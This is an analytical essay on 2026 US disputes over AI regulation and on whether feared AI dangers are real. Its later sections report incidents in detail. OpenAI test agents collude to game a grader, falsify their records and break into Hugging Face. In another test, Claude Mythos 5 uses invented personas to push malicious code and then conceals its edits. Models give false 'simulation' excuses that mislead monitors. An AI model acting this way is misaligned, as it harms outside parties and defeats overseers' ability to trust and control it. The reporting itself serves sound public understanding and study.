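Vance was more suspicious of the companies than of the technology. "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything," he said on 14 September. He felt "a little bit weird" about seeing so many frontier AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and thought it was "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name any companies or say what he thought might be hidden in their requests.

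Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, supplied the missing reasoning the same day in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026). He argued that large AI companies can afford safety teams, lawyers and staff to deal with government requirements, while small ones cannot. Rules that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write could therefore protect them from new competitors.

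This is the best argument about motives on the administration's side, because regulatory capture is common and does not require a conspiracy. It works better against paperwork and mandatory tests than against Amodei's mandatory wait between rounds of self-improvement. The wait would apply first to the leading companies and give the others time to catch up, though the others would then find it hard to pull ahead.

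Trump's question about the history of business contradicts Vance's suspicion. Trump thought that the regulation the chief executives wanted, if "strongly implemented", would drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right, they can't be asking for it to make money. They might be foolish, as Trump implied, or they might believe the danger is real enough to justify that outcome. He seems to have meant the question as mockery, but it is one of the better reasons to think the executives are sincere.

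Huang has suggested that alarm over AI and hacking has another motive, which is to create demand for computer security. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before the summit. Investors seem to have agreed that security companies would benefit, since shares in CrowdStrike and others rose by 15% or more on 14 September. However, those companies had not started the alarm, and Coxon had just given up his job.

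Even a proven bad motive would not show that a warning was false. For example, a locksmith benefits from warning people about burglary, but burglary is still a real risk.

### What a slowdown would cost

Trump's economic argument is that regulation would drive away investment in AI and data centres. He wrote on 14 September that they will be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil, gold or diamonds. His only concrete example that day was Google, which he said wanted to build a data centre in Finland because getting a permit in the United States was too difficult. That example is about building permits, and none of Amodei's three steps would make those harder to get.

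The steps could still affect data centres indirectly, because a company that trains models more slowly may need fewer chips. Investors clearly considered this. On Monday 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay, Nvidia fell 3.4% and other chipmakers also fell by more than 3%. Yet shares in Meta and Alphabet rose, Roytburg reported, even though both companies develop AI. Both also spend heavily on chips, so investors may have expected them to save money, or to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. Whatever the reason, investors expected a slowdown to reduce the earnings of companies that sell the equipment, not to hurt the whole industry. Lower earnings are a real cost to those companies' shareholders but a poor measure of the cost to the country.

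AI's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is a better guide to that. The AI buildout had accounted for a large share of American economic growth in Trump's second term, according to Boak.

That share looks larger if one counts spending alone and ignores imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $80 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract the imports and GDP rises by $20 million. Chips are an obvious example of such imports, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

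Trump could reply that he was talking about the next 25 years, not just the building work so far. The administration expects the big gains to come later, when businesses that use AI become more productive. Amodei, on the other side of the dispute, also expects big gains and hopes that AI will cure most major diseases.

This makes the economic argument less decisive. If Trump's comparison is taken literally and AI is worth the same amount in each of the next 25 years, a one-year delay would lose 4% of the total value, while a catastrophe at the beginning would lose all of it. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. Making AI ten times as valuable would not change that threshold, because both losses would be ten times as large.

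The calculation leaves out, among other things, the patients who would die waiting for a cure, the risk that China would use the year to get ahead, and the people a catastrophe could kill. But it shows that the two sides disagree mainly about how large the danger is. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could believe that a year of extra research would lower the risk by four percentage points, while someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will see only the loss. Trump's economic argument depends on his claim that the disasters "won't happen", so it can't be used to support that claim.

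### What Trump said before and after

Trump was more willing to admit a downside in the spring. At a White House event for small businesses on 4 May, he recalled someone telling him that AI would take people's jobs. "Well, you're probably right, maybe a little bit," he had answered, "but it's going to create a lot of jobs." He also said the United States was leading China in AI and called the contest "very friendly competition" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs*, 2026). These remarks contain a better argument than the September posts, because he granted that one predicted harm was partly real and claimed that the gains would outweigh it.

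Trump's policy had also treated some AI dangers as real. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025, but in June 2026 he issued a fuller order of his own, in which he told national security agencies to develop ways of measuring how good advanced models are at hacking.

Trump had also used the phrase "the Golden Goose" before the September warnings. On 31 August, he told communities that refused data centres that they would end up "backwards and poor", and that they would have only themselves to blame if the country killed "the Golden Goose", according to Herrington (2026), in *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*. Two weeks later he used the same phrase against people worried about AI taking over. He seems to have treated the researchers' warnings as part of his existing fight over data centres, which would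 help explain why he said so much about growth and so little about what the researchers feared.

Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) reports that aides had urged Trump to change course and announce AI rules in a prime-time address.

Trump moved slightly towards the people issuing the warnings at the end of the month. Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) reported that on 29 September, after meeting some of the industry's best-known executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation". The remark implied that AI needed some kind of control and that the companies should provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI later did something close to this when they let in outside evaluators, but self-regulation would not satisfy Amodei, who wants a law.

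Coxon had resigned because he thought two companies were racing towards superintelligence, but Trump's support for it did not change. On 21 September, Trump wrote that "we will be careful", but in the same sentence he promised to "only encourage" AI, or "SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)". Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026) reported that he said on 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, that only "foolish" leaders would say no to superintelligence.

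## Critics who distrust both the White House and the AI companies

On 14 September, Trump blamed the fear of an AI takeover on "Radical Left Dumocrats". That description does not fit Steve Bannon, Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026), published on 15 September, reports that both men think unchecked AI is dangerous and Washington is too slow to rein it in. They have not sided with the AI companies either, and think a few rich technologists are making decisions that belong to the public.

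Other critics distrust the warnings themselves. They suspect that a chief executive who predicts disaster is also promoting a product or hoping for rules that would hurt competitors.

### Conservatives who break with Trump

Amy Kremer set up several groups to support Trump during his first campaign and term. She helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, she now chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI companies and was created with help from a nonprofit AI safety organisation.

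In May, Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies, asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Bannon among the signatories, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* adds that around three dozen were church leaders. Google, Microsoft, xAI and others had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for security reviews, but the signatories wanted the tests to be compulsory. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

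In *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*, an AFP report published by News Times, Kremer complains that there are "more regulations on a ham sandwich" than on AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who works with Sanders, has said that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Both are exaggerating, because laws against fraud and hacking also apply to AI companies. But no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, and Kremer and Casar want a check like the permit a food truck needs before it can sell food.

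Bannon worries most about workers. He thinks AI could "crush the working class", and he expected Trump's enthusiasm for it to hurt the Republicans badly in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election, according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working*. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri gave a similar warning about jobs at a conservative conference.

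Data centres make this complaint stronger, because companies often build them in rural areas that voted heavily for Trump. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told AFP that people there already felt "ignored or neglected by regular politics". Trump says that towns that refuse data centres will end up poor, but a data centre may create few jobs, in which case most of the wealth goes to owners who live elsewhere. The best reply is that a town can tax the site. Many politicians in both parties used to welcome data centres for the tax revenue and the construction work, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

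Some conservatives also have a religious objection. Joe Allen, who worked on Bannon's *War Room* show and helped found Humans First, opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. He thinks many Silicon Valley leaders hold this belief, and that it should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. Hawley made a similar argument in his conference speech, saying "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth", according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025).

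Allen would object even to a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers intended, and perhaps object more strongly, so alignment research could not satisfy him. He also thinks the predictions of doom are exaggerated, so Trump's mockery of marching robots does not apply to him.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, disagrees with Trump about who should regulate AI. When the White House tried to stop states from passing AI laws, DeSantis compared the attempt to mask mandates during the coronavirus pandemic. He warned of "massive companies that have hugely concentrated power over our society", the Daily Herald reported. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also objected, as did Byron Donalds, the congressman Trump backed to succeed DeSantis. Donalds broke with Trump on the same day in June that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Latin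 Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

DeSantis did not change his mind after Trump called himself the only guardrail AI needs, as Turner reported in *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers* (2026). In October, DeSantis attacked Altman for saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. Altman's remark is true of almost every useful technology, including cars. DeSantis has a stronger point if the people harmed are not the ones who benefit and never had a say.

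Kremer does not blame Trump. In June she still called his leadership "absolutely amazing", and said that technology companies had "built a moat around the White House" that kept ordinary people's worries from reaching him. This lets her oppose the policy while still supporting him, but it also implies that he would change course if he heard the worries. By September he had clearly heard them, and he called them a hoax. He later called for self-regulation, after meeting industry executives. This supports Kremer's view that the companies can reach him more easily than the public can, but gives her less reason to hope that reaching him would help.

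### Sanders and the left

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, also starts with jobs. He asked at a press conference with union leaders how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street without planning" for what happens next, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. He accepts that AI has some good uses, but he objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding how everyone else will live with it.

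He has proposed three main bills. In March, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would keep the moratorium in force until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The government would have to review and approve AI products before release.
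- Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public would have to share in the companies' wealth.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs.
- Affected communities could approve or reject each site.

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

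A moratorium on new data centres is an indirect way to make AI safer. Companies could go on training more powerful models in the data centres they already have, and those with the most computers today would gain an advantage over anyone who still needed to build. A moratorium makes more sense as a way to bargain, because the companies badly need new data centres and would have a reason to accept conditions they would otherwise fight. But some of the conditions are so broad that it could last for many years. One is preventing AI from displacing workers, which no government has found a way to do with any major technology.

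In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public 50% ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill is his most direct answer to concentrated power, and it would give people who lost their jobs to AI a share of what AI earned. But it is in tension with his wish to slow AI down, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it stopped the company from releasing a model.

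The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but his office called it "forthcoming".

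The ban's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If Astra does qualify, the permanent ban could cover a product already on sale. Sanders could largely fix this by removing the word "match".

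His best argument concerns the companies' own promises. In an open letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on 10 August, Sanders (2026) reminded them that each company had committed to stop or delay its work if the technology became too dangerous to handle. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if capabilities reached a critical threshold without strong safeguards. Sanders told them that the technology had reached that point. As evidence he cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. He also quoted Trump's CIA director comparing AI models to "digital nuclear weapons".

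The companies could answer that they had not reached their thresholds, and Sanders did not show that they had. But the promises were weak because each company judged for itself whether its promise had taken effect. Even someone who thinks Sanders was wrong about the timing could agree with him that an outsider should make that judgment.

Sanders is on weaker ground when he relies on executives' forecasts about jobs. The moratorium bill cites Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It also cites Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expects AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders thinks these men put profit ahead of the public, yet he accepts their forecasts about their own products, even though such forecasts also advertise those products to employers.

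### The charge that alarm is good for business

Some critics see the warnings as advertising. Axios summarises one version of their argument, that "doomerism" is itself a form of hype and that people should pay attention to AI's effects on a human scale. On this view, a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful, while people talk less about the duller problems the company is causing now.

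Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset distrusts nearly everyone involved. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026), he found Jacob Coxon's interviews vague and noted that Coxon seemed to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months. He wanted "harder evidence" of what Coxon had seen there. He also pointed out that Coxon was wrong to say nothing ever leaks from Anthropic. Shultz thought Coxon's post had drowned out two news reports that deserved more attention. The Intercept's report covered AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon, and The American Prospect's alleged that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development.

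This is a fair criticism of Coxon as a witness. Someone can be sincere and still know little about what a company's leaders are planning. But Shultz published on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, so he was judging the companies before they had promised to slow down. OpenAI's later pause and Anthropic's postponement of a model required a bigger sacrifice than a post on X, though they don't prove that the companies are serious about a long slowdown.

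In an interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei responded to the suggestion that his warnings were good branding. He said that people could already check some of them, because they were about what models do now, and that he would not always be right about the rest. The first part of this answer has since gained support, because the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that gained nothing from OpenAI's publicity. The second part does little to make the larger predictions, such as human extinction, more or less credible.

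Warning about AI's dangers is also a risky way to advertise it. Sanders quotes Amodei, Altman and Musk in the opening pages of a bill that would stop them from building data centres. A company that only wanted to impress investors could boast about curing diseases, which would make AI sound just as powerful and give senators much less support for restricting the industry.

In October 2025, while he was still Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported a California AI safety law partly because the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer about small companies, which would be paying Anthropic for its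 models rather than competing with it.

Capture can also produce weak rules. Kremer's claim about a moat is an accusation of capture too, but she alleges that the companies paid to be left alone. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes a Trump executive order on AI as "blatant industry capture". Sacks and other investors who want few rules also have money at stake. Both strict rules and no rules would help somebody in the industry, so it is not enough to show that a policy would do so.

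A suspicious reader of Amodei's plan could also call it a cartel. In an ordinary cartel, companies agree to produce less so they can charge more. If the frontier AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, each could earn money from its current model for longer and spend less on the next one, without fear of losing customers to a better product.

The government support that Amodei wants would make such an agreement public, but it would not prove that its purpose was safety. From 1938 to 1978 a federal agency controlled American airlines' routes and fares, and the established airlines were largely content with that. A better test of its purpose is what the agreement would restrict. Amodei asks for limits on capability gains that outpace safety work. Companies could still undercut each other's prices, and slower rivals could catch up. If the companies ever asked for limits on prices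 or newcomers, the accusation would be much harder to answer.

None of these charges explains why people who do not own AI companies, such as Kremer and Sanders, are also worried. Both want stricter rules than Amodei did in September. They may have believed the hype, but Sanders also relies on scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who thought the summer's incidents "should serve as a wake-up call". The executives' motives are a good reason to seek evidence from other sources.

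### What each group would accept

Humans First asked for compulsory government testing before release, which Amodei now supports too. The signatories asked Trump to order the testing himself, so it could happen without waiting for Congress. He might agree, since he calls himself the guardrail. Kremer also wants an end to new data centres, which neither Trump nor Amodei would give her. DeSantis would settle for states being free to pass their own laws. On that he is closer to Amodei, who wants federal law to set a minimum, than to Trump, his fellow Republican.

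Bannon would probably want more than testing. *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that in March he signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. So did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Bannon agrees with Sanders about the ban and disagrees with both Trump and Amodei.

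Sanders and Amodei could agree on a slowdown that includes China. Sanders wants an international pause that includes an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* points out that his proposal leaves enforcement open. Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone, but the moratorium bill quotes him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so too. Sanders also has a little in common with Trump on public ownership. He supported the Trump administration's decision to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

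Shultz asks for evidence more than for any particular law. Embedded evaluators could supply some of it if the companies let them publish their findings. Investors who fear regulatory capture might accept the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams contrasts it with the much stronger Sanders bill. Voluntary guidelines would cost a start-up little and would probably suit Trump. They would not satisfy Humans First, which wrote to him in May that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

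## Whether the feared events could happen

Trump never listed the "things that won't happen". His later posts ridiculed the idea of an AI takeover or the destruction of humanity, but the people he was answering had also warned about job losses, criminals and governments misusing AI, and AI agents attacking computers against instructions. The evidence for these predictions ranges from employment statistics to argument alone.

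### Lost jobs and deliberate misuse

Trump conceded in May that AI would eliminate some jobs, and the 2026 studies are mixed on how many. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is probably not the only cause (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That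 is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month. AI is probably leaving some young people without work, but losses so far are far smaller than the half of all entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei forecast could disappear within five years.

People have also begun to misuse AI. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. Governments spread propaganda long before AI, so in these cases AI made propaganda cheaper to produce rather than creating a new kind of danger.

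Hacking is more worrying. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company did not know whose system it was. The company suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) without safeguards, and it told the police. It turned out that no criminal was involved, but Hugging Face could not tell that from the attack, and a criminal with a similar model could do much the same.

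Hugging Face's experience also supports Trump's dislike of guardrails. Its staff, who had noticed the break-in with the help of AI, asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Crude safeguards can therefore slow defenders down without stopping an attacker who has removed them.

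### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

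Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents on a shared company system, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

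Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took four hours to develop a way of producing the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

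After taking over from the agent that started the message board, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to tamper with the grading, others tried to swap their practice programs for easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so the others could learn from the result. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressured them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget ended its reasoning with the words "Sacrifice rational" and agreed after hesitating.

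The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents were looking for material there that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had already spent at least four hours on the message board.

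Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down but does not know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and, by 19 July, had gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI staff discovered the activity only after that, when a security alert led them to it.

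### What the agents seemed to want

METR judged the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This leaves open whether the agents have desires. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Ninety-seven wrote about getting access to the grader or information about it, and 89 about getting solutions or records of other attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computing infrastructure, and 21 wrote about helping other agents. METR did not have time to check this sorting carefully.

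The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these results suggests that they were trying to hurt Hugging Face or take over anything. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that a trivial goal was enough to produce a break-in at a company with no part in the test. People who fear an AI takeover have long argued that a system with almost any goal would find it useful to gather access and resources first. The 66 agents that took an interest in credentials and infrastructure are a small-scale example.

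The agents often knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then gave its reasons for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it." Such concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent asked the others about emailing a real researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a person. A few agents refused to join the attack. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did.

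The agents were too willing to take orders from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because it recognised that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

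At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their records. About 7% succeeded, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, and METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people.

That last finding is less secure than the head counts. Three people could not read more than a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Its output tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

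### The damage and what limited it

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained some internal data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents tampered with the models and data it offers to the public. It later established that the only customer content they opened was five datasets of solutions to hacking tests. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

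Amodei has argued that only the agents' limited abilities prevented a catastrophe, but METR describes a case in which restraint also mattered. One agent had a stolen key that would have let it delete some of Hugging Face's working machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept exploring the company's systems.

OpenAI had also left off most of its protections to measure what the models could do. It later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, some staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with an outage in July did not know what that meant.

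I am not fully convinced by the reasonable sceptical view that OpenAI was careless, that the remedy is known and that the episode is weak evidence about AI in general use, because companies run many agents. Suppose that one unprotected agent in 100 would attack an outside system, and that safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000. A company running a million agents would still have 100 that would attack, and the trouble in July began with a single message.

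### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. It ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

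In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm but admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

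Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%). The test conditions were very unusual. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, without telling them not to use it against real people. A mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible in some runs, though Mythos 5 misbehaved in others where it had everything it needed.

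In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulated conditions to test whether Mythos 5 might have thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. An excuse is a weak defence if a model gives it whether or not it is true. Such an excuse also makes monitoring harder, because a person reading the model's reasoning may accept it.

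In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. If better training explains the improvement, the companies may be fixing the problem as they go, and Trump has a good reason for optimism. If the models behave well because they recognise a test, the result is weak evidence of how they would behave outside one.

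Anthropic has also examined four incidents in which Claude reached the real internet during a hacking test after being told it had no access. A search that included a closer look at 9.2 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious. In Anthropic's tests, newer models acted harmfully much less often, though still often enough to concern the company. Serious misconduct of this kind therefore seems rare, at least where companies have looked for it.

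### From a small incident to a disaster

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes break rules they understand in order to finish a task, but not that a catastrophe will follow. To cause one, agents would also have to keep going when people tried to stop them, defeat well-defended systems and do great damage before anyone regained control. In July the agents were not very persistent. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some waited or told the other agents that the access was gone.

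The case for expecting something worse therefore rests on a forecast that agents will become more capable faster than they become better behaved. The evidence on capability is strong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April. The December test had no active defenders, and a mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so it does not prove that they could beat a real company's security team. But AI hacking skill is plainly growing fast enough for Amodei's warning about a huge network of hijacked computers to be taken seriously.

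The evidence on behaviour is less clear. The newer Claude models' results suggest improvement, unless the models were just recognising a test. Defenders will also have better AI, and Hugging Face has already benefited from it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, still called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A more capable group of agents might give no useful warning if it hid its work better or did serious damage on its first attempt.

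### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time available to fix these problems, and the best evidence on whether it has started is contradictory. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

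Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). I put more weight on the October figures, because they come from measurements and an executive has reasons to make a product sound impressive. Both accounts could still be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out, help from AI could have kept the index rising steadily.

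Having AI write most of the code does not by itself make research much faster. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If AI eliminates 60 days of a 100-day project, for example, the other 40 remain, so the project goes 2.5 times as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a company could see little change for years and then a large, sudden one. But experiments also take computer time, which could hold the speed well below these limits.

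In February Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple eight-parameter model to forecast that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. METR has since tried to measure how close agents are to being worth their cost in research, by comparing the cost of solving a problem with agents and with people, including experiments as well as labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that early results were underwhelming on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but that the newest models could do better. Neither result shows that AI is already improving itself in a runaway loop. Amodei, who thinks self-improvement is the main cause of the recent speed-up, may be seeing something at Anthropic that DeepMind had not seen by October, but he has not published a comparable index.

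### Takeover and extinction

No experiment can directly show whether AI will take over, so this part of the dispute depends on forecasts. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

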